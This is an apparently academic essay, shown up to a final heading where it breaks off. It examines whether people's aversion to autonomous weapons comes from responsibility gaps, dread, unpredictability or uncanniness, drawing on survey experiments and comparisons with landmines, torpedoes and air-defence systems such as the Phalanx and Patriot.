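Endangering a million people saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes those people five times as likely to die for the sake of the rest. The unequal reduction puts nobody at greater risk, because even the half who benefit less are safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be justified in the same way. The army's own soldiers escape the danger altogether, and the enemy's civilians must also face less risk than they would from an all-human army. The army must then make that risk as low as the technology allows.

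If they are right, the farmer's family may have to accept that nobody is to blame, as long as the drone made him safer than a pilot would have. The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that people object because no one would be responsible, since people drive over bridges without dreading a collapse that would be nobody's fault. A defender could reply that having someone to blame matters more when someone has released a machine in order to kill. That may be so, but then the lack of anyone to blame explains the aversion only in combination with something else about killing.

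### Killings that go as planned

Suppose the farmer is away and the missile kills only the five insurgents, all of them lawful targets. Nobody has been wrongfully harmed, so there is no responsibility gap. Yet people still feel that a machine should not make this decision. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, people preferred the colonel to the computer about as strongly after a successful strike as after a disastrous one.

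Someone who favours the responsibility explanation could answer that people judge the weapon before they know how each strike will end. An uninsured driver does wrong even on a day without an accident, because she could not pay for the damage if she caused one. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on the chance of a wrongful death. If it is right, people should object less as that chance falls, and not at all if they are certain that only lawful targets will die.

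Sparrow's premise about respect applies more widely, because he thinks that someone should take responsibility for any enemy's death, whether or not the killing was lawful. But when a strike goes as planned, the commander can take responsibility, because he sent the drone to kill insurgents and it did. Sparrow excused the commander in the other case because the machine had done something that he neither ordered nor controlled. If people still object that the commander never chose these five men, they are objecting to the missing intention, not to a lack of responsibility.

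### A promise to hold officers accountable

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling Americans that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. This is only weak evidence against the responsibility explanation, partly because a responsibility gap means that no one deserves punishment, and promising to punish someone does not change that. If Sparrow is right, an officer who could not control the machine does not deserve to be punished for what it did, so punishing him would be unjust.

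Participants may also have learned little new from the promise. Everyone had read about a UN-mandated force with a commander in charge, so, as the researchers suggest, people who had not read the promise could have assumed that someone would answer for mistakes. Other participants may have doubted that an army would punish its own officers, and a short passage in a story was unlikely to change their minds.

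The groups were also small, so the true effect of the promise could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 10. A 10-point rise would matter, but about three-quarters of people would still choose the pilot.

The better evidence is still that people's own beliefs about accountability did not predict which drone they chose. The odds ratios were 0.991 for legal accountability and 0.979 for moral responsibility, where 1 would mean no relationship. Still, someone may think that a program makes it harder, but not impossible, to assign responsibility. She may expect a longer investigation and be confident that investigators will find the culprit.

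Few participants in the main experiment mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice, although more than half of the opponents in Ipsos's polls picked it from a list. Perhaps people find the worry sensible once someone suggests it, but it isn't what first makes them object. However, many of Carpenter's respondents mentioned accountability in their own words, so it clearly matters to some opponents.

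### Do people think nobody is to blame?

A responsibility gap can explain the aversion only if people believe the gap exists. Most participants who read about the bombing of surrendering soldiers did not seem to believe this, since they held both the general and the AI responsible. A person who blames an AI, however mistakenly, has less reason to be disturbed that no one can be held responsible.

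Danaher suspects that blaming a robot would leave people unsatisfied. That could be true even of people who rate an AI as highly responsible, because they have not seen a court try to punish it. He also cites studies in which people held robots more responsible if the robots had more autonomy or looked more human. If people objected to autonomous weapons because there was no one to blame, they should object less to a highly autonomous weapon with a human face than to a plain drone, because they would find it easier to blame, but that would be surprising.

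Researchers could test whether a desire for retribution explains the objection by telling people that the government has promised to pardon the pilot for anything he does on the mission. If he kills the farmer unlawfully, he will deserve punishment but escape it, and the family will be as frustrated as if a program had fired. People who reject the program because they want someone punished should then prefer the pilot much less. If they still choose him by a wide margin, the desire for retribution cannot be their main reason.

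## Do dread, unpredictability and uncanniness produce the aversion?

People who reject the program might simply be afraid of it. A woman could believe that it makes no more mistakes than the pilot, have no view about dignity or blame, and still dread the thought of a machine picking out a hut. Psychologists have long studied why some dangers frighten people far out of proportion to the number of people they kill.

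### How psychologists measure dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic described the main method in *Perception of risk* (1987). Researchers ask people to rate hazards, such as nuclear power and X-rays, on many scales, including whether people can control the hazard, whether those exposed to it chose the risk, and whether it could kill many people at once. If people rate a hazard as uncontrollable, they often rate it as catastrophic too. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds these overlaps and replaces the many scales with a few underlying dimensions, or factors.

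Dread and unfamiliarity explain most of the differences in how people perceive hazards. Dread is high when people feel that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in who bears the risk. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of nearly every scale, whereas X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed much less threatening. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Expected deaths predicted these attitudes less well but closely matched experts' judgments of risk.

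Recent surveys have applied parts of this method to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade, including in warfare. Perceived risks and benefits together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how positively people valued these possibilities, and benefits mattered more. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used a similar approach to compare the public with academic experts. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured concern about 12 risks from AI, including autonomous weapons, and asked how risky it would be to use autonomous drones against threats.

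These surveys asked about risk in general, without the separate scales for control, catastrophe and novelty that produce Slovic's factors. Most ratings in the table below are therefore informed guesses about where the drone that attacked the hut would fall.

| Scale | Likely rating of the autonomous drone | Compared with the piloted drone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | High | No different | Both fire the same missile |
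| Involuntary | High for people on the ground | No different | Inference |
| Unfair in who bears the risk | High, since the side that sends it risks nobody | No different | Inference |
| Uncontrollable | High if nobody can call off the attack | Worse | Inference, supported by comments from experts |
| Catastrophic | Depends on how many drones run the same program | Worse | Inference |
| Dreaded | Fairly high | Worse | Survey ratings of worry |
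| New | Fairly high | Worse | Inference |
| Poorly understood | Fairly high | Worse | Inference, supported by comments from experts |
| Hidden or delayed in its effects | Low, since the explosion is immediate | No different | Inference |

Several of the features that make the autonomous drone frightening apply equally to the piloted one, so they cannot explain why people prefer the pilot. Only control, catastrophe and unfamiliarity could explain that preference.

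The people in these surveys are also in little danger from either drone. An American reading about a strike in Nigeria has less to dread than the farmer does. She might fear that such weapons will one day reach her own country, but that fear is about the technology's future, not the strike she is judging.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

People often call autonomous weapons unpredictable, which can mean three things. The simplest is that the weapons make many mistakes. Americans' estimates in *Algorithmic Aversion?* showed that they expect this, and evidence of accuracy should reassure them.

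A weapon could also make mistakes no more often than a pilot, but make ones that no pilot would. Suppose pilots sometimes mistake farmers carrying long tools at dusk for insurgents. The villagers can learn to leave their tools in the fields and be home before dark. A program might instead fire at a boy at midday because the pattern on his shirt resembles something in its training data. The villagers could not predict that, and the commander would not know when to keep the drone on the ground. The error rate is the same, but people have less control over the danger.

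Verdiesen, a Dutch army officer, interviewed six experts for the master's thesis *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), and they raised similar worries. One thought it would never be possible to verify how such complex systems would behave on a messy battlefield. Another gave the example of a weapon that attacks a particular radar signal. Other things may give off similar signals, he said, and an enemy could imitate the signal to lure the weapon elsewhere, so the weapon is less tightly constrained than it sounds. Such a weapon's behavior becomes harder to predict the longer it is out and the wider the area it covers.

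The third kind of unpredictability is that many copies of a program can fail together. A fault in the program may affect every drone that runs it, whereas a tired pilot makes a mistake on his own.

### The same expected deaths, but more dread

Suppose two weapons each kill 100 civilians over 100 strikes. The first kills one civilian in every strike, and the second kills all 100 in a single strike. Most people would probably dread the second weapon more. As Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains, people tend to fear a plane crash, which kills many at once, more than heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time.

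Shared faults can produce this pattern even when each drone is as safe as a pilot. Suppose 100 pilots each fly one mission, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake that kills ten civilians. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10. Now suppose 100 copies of a program replace the pilots, and the program has a 1% chance of having a fault that makes every copy kill ten civilians. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 1,000, which is also 10.

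| | 100 pilots with independent mistakes | 100 copies with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no civilian dies | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of at least 50 deaths | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 deaths | Practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number of deaths | About 10 | About 100 |

Real drones would fall somewhere in between, because some faults appear only in certain conditions. If *n* strikes each have a probability *p* of killing *k* civilians, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes in any two strikes, then the standard deviation is

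*k* × √(*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

With the numbers above, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 33, so even a small tendency to fail together makes a disaster much more likely.

It can be reasonable to dread a shared fault more than separate mistakes that kill the same number of people. A hundred deaths in one village may end it, while a hundred villages that lose one person each will carry on. A massacre can also widen a war. But this objection depends on how an army uses its drones, since it could run several different programs or send out a few drones first to see what they do. Human pilots can also fail together if they all have the same wrong map.

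Fear of mass failure does not explain the drone experiment's results well. The commander in the story was sending one drone on one mission, so a fault could not spread during the attack, but 86% of participants still chose the pilot when the stated risks were equal. Fear of mass failure could explain that choice only if participants were thinking about what might happen once armies adopted such drones widely.

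Verdiesen tested unpredictability more directly in a pilot study with 709 people, who read about a drone that defended a convoy, with or without killing bystanders. The drone was either controlled by a human operator or autonomous. Some versions of the story described the autonomous drone as able to learn, trained for its mission on a large set of data, or sometimes unpredictable. People felt much more uneasy about the autonomous drone than about the human operator. But their unease differed little between the autonomous versions, so calling the drone unpredictable did not seem to make it much more disturbing.

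Only about 50 people read each version with each outcome, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers called the drone "sometimes unpredictable" without specifying the kind of unpredictability. They also asked about the operator in the human version but about the drone in the others. This may have widened the gap between the human version and the others, since someone might have no complaint about the operator and still feel uneasy about his drone.

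### Can a drone without a face be uncanny?

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human unsettles people, and Mori called this dip in liking the "uncanny valley". Gray and Wegner (2012) argue in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that such robots disturb people because the robots seem able to feel.

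Gray and Wegner first showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its human-like face, while others saw only the wiring and electrical parts visible from behind. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The face made the robot more unnerving, raising the average from 1.32 to 1.77, although both scores are low. Participants who saw the face also thought the robot was more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

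In the next experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer without a face. In one version it was like a normal computer but more powerful. In another it could plan ahead and act independently, and in a third it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In a final experiment, a man was described to 44 people as normal, as unable to plan or set goals, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The table gives the average unease in both experiments.

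| Who or what people read about | Normal | Ability to plan changed | Ability to feel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, given the ability | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man, lacking the ability | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

People were disturbed by a computer that could feel and by a man who could not. Gray and Wegner conclude that we are happy for robots to do things but not to feel things.

The supercomputer shows that a machine can be uncanny without a face. But an autonomous drone plans and acts without feeling anything, so it resembles the computer that hardly disturbed anyone. If Gray and Wegner are right, people would find the drone uncanny only if they imagined that it hated the men in the hut or enjoyed killing them.

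A defender of the uncanniness explanation could instead point to the man, who is disturbing because people expect a human being to feel. If people also expect whoever decides to kill to be capable of feeling, a program that replaces the pilot might disturb them in the same way. This is possible, but it goes beyond the experiment, because nobody expects a computer to feel. The argument also brings the explanation close to a moral one. Bigman and Gray found that people care about a decider's capacity for feeling when they judge who may make a decision, and someone could think that capacity matters without finding anything creepy.

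Gray and Wegner's study had only about 15 people read about each computer, so it could easily have missed a small effect of planning. Other research suggests that a machine that plans can be somewhat eerie. In four online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), people read descriptions of a new generation of robots. They found robots that could feel the eeriest, but they also found robots that could plan and control themselves eerier than robots that were mere tools. In Verdiesen's pilot study, people who thought that the decider had more capacity to think, set goals and act freely felt slightly more uneasy, but the correlation was only about 0.08, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in unease.

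Sundvall and colleagues review studies of people's moral judgments about robots. In one by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, people thought decisions in trolley-type dilemmas were less moral when a robot with a human-like face made them than when a human or a faceless robot did. Bertram Malle and colleagues found instead that a human-like appearance led people to judge a robot as they would a person. In a similar dilemma, people blamed both a human and a humanoid robot more for sacrificing one person to save others than for doing nothing, but they blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. Neither result suggests that a drone with no face would be especially repellent.

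Autonomy itself may matter more than appearance. Sundvall and colleagues also describe a study by Jakub Złotowski and others, who showed people videos of various robots. People who had heard that the robots could make their own decisions saw robots as a greater threat than people who had heard that the robots could only follow commands. This finding applies directly to the two drones, but it shows fear of an independent machine rather than the eerie feeling that an almost human face produces.

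Two of Verdiesen's experts did react strongly to pictures of drones with no face. She asked each expert to choose images of autonomous weapons and explain what they stood for. One said the experimental combat aircraft Taranis and nEUROn "look and feel as you can lose control over them", and another called the Taranis "very sinister", with its stacks of warheads in front of it. But both experts campaigned against autonomous weapons and knew what the aircraft might one day do. Someone who thought a pilot was inside might find the same sleek shape merely impressive.

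### Worry among Dutch defence staff and American civilians

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compared how much people worried about a strike with how much they thought it respected human dignity. In their scenario, a drone is protecting a military convoy near Mosul, Iraq. It detects a vehicle approaching at high speed, carrying four people with large weapon-shaped objects, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four people and five children playing near the road.

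The same nine deaths occur in every version. Some participants read about a human-operated drone, some about an autonomous one, and some about an autonomous one that "independently deliberates" and weighs the pros and cons before attacking. They then rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements such as "The actions of the drone worry me."

The first study had 239 participants from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, of whom 149 were military and 90 civilian. The second had 294 civilians from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

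| Average agreement (0–100) | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone | Autonomous drone that deliberates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch defence staff** | | | |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67 | 72 |
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| I trust it to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| **Mechanical Turk civilians** | | | |
| The drone's actions worry me | 58 | 66 | 70 |
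| Its actions respect human dignity | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| I trust it to act correctly in future | 43 | 40 | 42 |

Autonomy raised worry by 14 to 19 points among the Dutch staff and by 8 to 12 points among the civilians. Verdiesen and colleagues report averages but not standardised effect sizes. If the standard deviation was 25 to 30 points, as it often is on a scale like this, the effect would be roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation for the Dutch staff and a quarter to a half for the civilians. Among the Dutch staff, the differences in worry, dignity and trust between the human-operated and autonomous drones were statistically significant, but those between the two autonomous drones were not.

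According to the article's abstract, both groups saw less respect for dignity in autonomous weapons, but the averages show this only for the Dutch staff. The civilians gave all three drones almost the same low rating. This fits the larger survey by Rosendorf and colleagues, in which most Americans saw no difference in dignity.

The civilians trusted the autonomous drones about as much as the human-operated one to act correctly in future, and they thought the three strikes equally fair and equally harmful. But they worried more about the autonomous drones and supported their use less. If these averages are right, the extra worry did not come mainly from expecting more mistakes or from thinking the strike more unjust.

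The Dutch results need more caution. Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on, so the sample doesn't represent the ministry. The plain autonomous version also had 32 more participants than the human-operated one, although the software should have divided people evenly. Verdiesen suspects that some people expected a survey about autonomous weapons and gave up when they saw an ordinary drone. If the people who stayed were calmer about ordinary drones, the gap in worry would look larger than it is.

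The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether their questions measured what they were meant to. "Worry" is especially ambiguous, because a person may worry that a drone will malfunction or about what her country is becoming. Verdiesen and colleagues first treated anxiety as a moral value but later conceded that it is an emotion.

### Does the fear cause the moral judgment?

The Dutch staff who read about the autonomous drones were more worried and also saw less respect for dignity, but this doesn't show whether either reaction caused the other. Dread may lead people to conclude that the weapon is wrong, or they may worry about it because they already think it is wrong. Both reactions may also have a common cause, such as the belief that a machine has no conscience.

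Research on risk shows how hard these possibilities are to separate. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* notes that people tend to see technologies they find useful as safer, and risky ones as less beneficial. A dangerous technology can be very useful, so a general liking or dislike may be influencing both answers. It could also influence people's answers about fear and wrongness, and it could explain the very close fit that Brauner and colleagues found between risk, benefit and value.

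Two findings count against the idea that fear simply turns into moral condemnation. The American civilians worried more about the autonomous drones but did not think the strike less fair. In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The second finding is weaker evidence, because a general fear of AI isn't the same as dread of a particular weapon, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that their risk question may partly have measured how much AI was on people's minds.

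An experiment could test whether dread causes the moral judgment by changing people's fear without changing the weapon. Researchers could play a low hum while participants read about either the pilot's strike on the hut or the program's, and tell half of them that the hum makes most people uneasy. Those participants could then blame the hum for any dread they felt. If dread causes the judgment, they should judge the program's strike less harshly than participants who heard the hum without the explanation, while their view of the pilot's strike should hardly change. If they dreaded the program less but still thought its strike just as wrong, the judgment would not depend on the dread. Adding an off switch to the weapon would not isolate the effect of dread, because a switch also gives a human the chance to show mercy, which may matter morally.

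Researchers could test the opposite direction by giving some participants an argument that machine killing is no worse than shelling, without any information about safety. If the people it persuaded also became less worried, at least some of the fear would follow from the moral judgment. If changing either reaction left the other unchanged, fear and judgment would merely occur together. The experiment with the hum would need about 800 people in each of its four groups to reliably detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations that occurs for the program but not for the pilot. Each group would be more than ten times as large as the group that read about the human-operated drone in the Dutch study.

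## Is the intuition consistent with accepting mines, homing weapons and automatic air defences?

Armies and navies have long used weapons that kill without a person choosing each victim, and most people hardly think about them. Anyone who objects to the program that picked out the hut may have to explain why these older weapons are different.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with landmines. The blog post *'Not Worse than Landmines'* (2024) quotes a talk in which he replied to critics who say a robot should never decide who lives and dies. He asked what is so moral about a landmine, which would blow up a bus full of children as readily as a Russian tank. His question works only against people who accept landmines, and many of his critics don't. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also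 helped found the campaign to ban landmines. But few of these critics want to ban torpedoes, or the guns that shoot down missiles before they hit a ship.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The challenge is that these three claims are inconsistent:

1. It is wrong in itself for a device to determine who dies.
2. Some long-accepted weapons determine who dies.
3. Using those weapons is not wrong in itself.

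If any two of the three claims are true, the third is false. The argument doesn't show which claim to give up, so it doesn't by itself refute the intuition that machines should not decide to kill.

People can also accept a weapon they think is wrong in itself. A sailor, for example, might accept a gun that chooses its own targets because it saves everyone on her ship. Most people have never considered how a torpedo finds its target, so their silence is only weak evidence that they approve.

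The claim about devices is also broader than the intuition, which is about machines that *decide* to kill. A loose roof tile can determine who dies without deciding anything. Whether the intuition is consistent with accepting the older weapons therefore depends largely on whether those weapons decide, or do something similar enough.

Kahn writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that people who want to ban autonomous weapons for violating dignity need to find a feature that all of these weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. He says they have struggled to agree on one.

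### How the older weapons work

A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine arms it and leaves. When someone steps on it, the pressure releases a spring-loaded pin, which strikes a detonator. The soldier decides where to put the mine and its designers decide roughly how much weight sets it off, but nobody decides who will step on it or when. It could be an enemy soldier the next morning or a child thirty years after the war.

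A submarine crew usually fires an acoustic homing torpedo at a particular ship. The crew sets the torpedo's course, depth and how far it travels before homing starts. The torpedo's microphones then pick up propeller noise, or echoes of its own sound pulses. It steers towards the source and explodes when it hits the ship or comes close enough. The crew can steer some modern torpedoes through a trailing wire, but a torpedo without one may hit a different ship. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisy decoys to draw homing torpedoes away, and German crews dived after firing so that the torpedo wouldn't turn back towards their own submarine. Some writers already call torpedoes autonomous, according to The Gradient.

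People can launch a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars, without first finding a radar. They choose an area and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. The Harpy then flies to the area and circles, for hours if necessary. If it detects a matching signal, it dives on the source and explodes.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. When the crew puts it in automatic mode, its radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer uses their speed and course to identify which ones threaten the ship. The gun then fires up to 75 rounds a second, while the radar tracks both the target and the bullets to correct the aim. The crew decides when the gun is on and can order it to stop. But an attack may last only seconds, which the essay for ICRAC says is too little time for meaningful human control.

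The Patriot defends a much larger area from the ground. Its computer classifies objects as aircraft or missiles by their speed, height and path, and checks for a radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft. An operator has to approve each launch in one mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions such incidents as a sign that armies already struggle with highly automated systems. In March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. In April, another battery's computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. By most accounts, an officer ordered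 the launchers to be ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

A person approved the launch that killed the two British airmen, but he had little information except the computer's mistaken output. Someone who thinks that human approval makes a killing better has to explain what this approval added. The deaths led to inquiries into identification and training, but not to a campaign against automatic air defences.

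The Harpy, and the Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, already meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* notes that the United States' definition is broad enough to include weapons that a human supervisor can override. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) covers air defences, guided munitions and loitering weapons in its survey of existing "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" systems. People who tell a pollster that they oppose autonomous weapons may not know that some have been in service for decades.

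### Six ways to tell the weapons apart

A defender of the intuition needs a distinction that separates the drone in the hut example from the older weapons. The table shows whether each of six distinctions does this. Mines count as accepted weapons here because armies used them freely for most of the twentieth century, although many governments have since banned them.

| Question | Mine | Torpedo | Harpy | Phalanx | Patriot, automatic | Drone at the hut | Weapons on the wrong side |
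|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target a person or an object? | Person | Ship | Radar | Missile or aircraft | Missile or aircraft | Person | Mine |
| Did a human choose the particular target? | No | Usually | No | No | No | No | Mine, Harpy, Phalanx, Patriot |
| How limited are the area and time? | Tiny area, no time limit | Kilometres, minutes | Large area, hours | Close to the ship, while switched on | Large area, while switched on | Around a village, one mission | Mine, Harpy, perhaps Patriot |
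| Is the use defensive? | Usually | Often not | No | Yes | Yes | No | Torpedo, Harpy |
| How predictable is the trigger? | Very | Fairly | Fairly | Fairly | Less so | Least | Perhaps Patriot |
| Does the device decide or merely react? | Reacts | Mostly reacts | Matches a signal to a list | Assesses threats | Classifies and selects | Classifies and selects | Patriot, perhaps Phalanx and Harpy |

The best test is whether the target is a person, because it misclassifies only the mine. But a torpedo aimed at a ship may kill a hundred sailors, and their families would take little comfort in knowing that the target was the ship. A defender of the test could answer that the torpedo attacks something the enemy fights with and the sailors die because they are aboard, whereas the program at the hut attacks the men themselves because of how it classifies them.

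Limits on area and time help a commander know what he is attacking. But in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, most participants preferred the pilot even for a single mission with equal risks. Even if the drone could search only one field for ten minutes, the program would still pick the victims.

Defensive use doesn't remove the objection either. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in all nine countries gave their lowest rating to an autonomous system that defended against enemy units. Verdiesen's participants worried about an autonomous drone protecting a convoy.

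The Phalanx may seem acceptable for the narrower reason that it usually destroys missiles, which have nobody inside, and that no person could react in time. The essay for ICRAC argues for exempting such weapons from a ban, but only while they defend an inhabited place against incoming weapons. Its author wants people to supervise them continuously and to keep them switched off until there is warning of an attack.

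This exemption is reasonable, but the appeal to speed could justify much more. Sparrow thinks air combat may become so fast that only autonomous weapons can react in time to survive. If speed alone excuses a machine's decision to kill, armies could excuse more and more such decisions by building faster weapons. A better reason for the exemption is that a missile has nobody inside, because that reason would not excuse a drone that kills people, however fast it is.

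A predictable trigger is not enough either. Suppose a commander sets up a gun near the village that fires at any warm body larger than a dog. Its trigger is predictable, but it would kill the farmer along with the insurgents, and most people would surely find it worse than the drone. Predictability helps when it lets innocent people stay out of the way, but the farmer can do that only if someone warns him.

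The distinction between deciding and reacting is closest to the wording of the intuition. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* similarly distinguishes autonomy from automation, in which a system follows fixed rules that people wrote. It calls landmines fully automated because they lie passively until something triggers them.

But one can describe a mine and a targeting program in the same way. Each takes a measurement *x*, calculates a score *s*(*x*), and attacks if

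*s*(*x*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that people have set. For the mine, *x* is the pressure on the plate and the score is just that pressure. For the drone, *x* might be a video image, and the score might come from a program with millions of adjustable numbers that give a high score to images resembling insurgents. If the mine merely reacts, it isn't obvious at what level of complexity reacting turns into deciding.

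Sparrow therefore narrows the usual definition by counting a weapon as autonomous only if it is so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He means this to exclude automatic weapons such as the Phalanx. The word "why" is needed to exclude mines, because it is uncertain whom a mine will kill even though the reason it explodes is known.

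Sparrow's condition picks out an interesting group of weapons, but uncertainty is probably not what troubles people about the hut. If engineers could explain exactly why the program had chosen those men, people might trust it more, but someone who thinks a machine should not decide who dies would still object.

According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, the Dutch government has taken the view that a weapon can be under meaningful human control if people control the criteria for its targets, even if nobody confirms each attack. This can explain why people accept the Harpy and the Phalanx. But the commander who sent the drone also controlled its criteria when he told it to attack insurgents near the village. The Dutch view therefore makes the drone acceptable too, as long as it is well designed and tested, so this view can't explain why people object to the drone.

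None of the six distinctions alone separates the drone from the accepted weapons, but two of them together do. The drone classifies and selects its targets, and those targets are people. The Patriot also classifies and selects its targets, but they are missiles and aircraft. The mine kills people, but it doesn't classify them and would also explode under an animal.

### Why governments banned anti-personnel mines

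Governments gave reasons for banning mines other than the idea that no device should determine who dies, so the ban doesn't suggest that people have always had this intuition and applied it to the most obvious case.

The preamble to the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines says that these mines kill or maim hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians and especially children. It adds that they hold back reconstruction and have severe consequences for years after they are laid. It also cites the rule that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants, and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, say that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions successfully used the rule on distinguishing civilians from combatants. They warn that the same argument could backfire against autonomous weapons, because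 it implies that a weapon becomes acceptable once it can make that distinction.

One detail of the treaty does resemble the intuition, because the law depends on whether a person or a device triggers the explosion. The treaty bans mines that explode because a person approaches or touches them, but a soldier may use a directional mine such as the American Claymore if he sets it off himself. If he attaches the same mine to a tripwire, it becomes illegal.

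Concern for civilians explains this rule just as well. A soldier watching the path can see that a child is coming and choose not to set off the mine, but a tripwire sets it off whoever touches it. The treaty also leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, although they too explode without anyone choosing the victims. If the governments had objected to devices determining who dies, they would have had a reason to ban these mines as well.

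The treaty on cluster munitions is even harder to reconcile with the intuition. The essay for ICRAC explains that the treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Governments treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to allow it, because such a weapon endangers civilians less than one that scatters hundreds of unreliable bomblets.

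Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. This suggests that countries can drop even a strong objection to a weapon when they feel threatened. Similarly, American opposition to autonomous weapons fell when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had built them first.

So the mine ban is poor evidence that governments had the intuition. But a weapon can be wrong for more than one reason, and governments usually give the one they can agree on. Someone may support the ban because mines kill children and also believe no one should leave killing to a pressure plate.

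### Does calling it a robot make the difference?

People may react differently to the older weapons simply because nobody calls them robots. Psychologists have tested whether a device's name affects how much people blame it for an accident.

For *Hazardous machinery* (2023), Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 short stories in which a device injures someone in a setting such as a factory or a hospital. In one, a metal rod that the device is moving pierces the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. The stories called the device an "autonomous robot" half the time and a "machine" the other half, but were otherwise identical. Each of the 145 participants read eight stories and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the device was to blame and that it had mental capacities such as self-control.

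People blamed the "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more on average. They also rated its mental capacities 0.27 points higher, which statistically accounted for about half the difference in blame. The name had almost no effect on how much they blamed the manager responsible for safety. A second experiment with 143 people found a similar difference in blame of 0.35 points. Participants thought neither device could feel anything, so imagined emotions don't explain the extra blame for the robot.

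In a third experiment, 282 people read about a humanoid military robot with a machine gun. Half of them read that it had more sophisticated sensors and needed less human oversight. During a raid to capture or kill a terrorist, the robot fired in unclear circumstances and fatally wounded a girl. Participants gave the more sophisticated robot an average blame rating of 3.53 and the simpler one 2.95. They gave the officer who ordered its use a much higher rating, about 5.0 for both versions of the robot. They blamed the operator nearly as much as the officer.

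These results suggest that people see more of a mind in a device when someone calls it an autonomous robot. This could help explain why a "homing torpedo" or an "air defence system" attracts less attention than a "killer robot", even if all three select targets.

But the effect is small, at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Dawtry and Callan also measured how much people blamed the device after an accident, and someone can blame a robot more without thinking it was worse to use one.

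Participants may also have learned something from the name. They knew little about the device, so they could reasonably take "autonomous robot" to mean that it controlled its own movements. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a similar result from a study of 164 people, who tended to blame robots for workplace accidents only if they believed the robots were autonomous. People's beliefs about the device may matter more than its name.

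That would explain why Carpenter found almost no difference between "lethal robots" and dry military language. Both of her versions said that the machines would make lethal decisions, so the word "robot" added little. Labels also can't explain most of the preference for the pilot in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, because participants were comparing two drones and the story told them which one had a human choosing the target.

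Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that people paid more attention to conduct than to who or what was acting. In stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed both humans and machines more when they broke a norm than when they followed it, and the difference was about the same for each. Because the study compares machines with people rather than one device under two names, it doesn't contradict Dawtry and Callan. But it counts against the idea that people simply condemn whatever sounds like a robot.

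### Giving up, extending or narrowing the intuition

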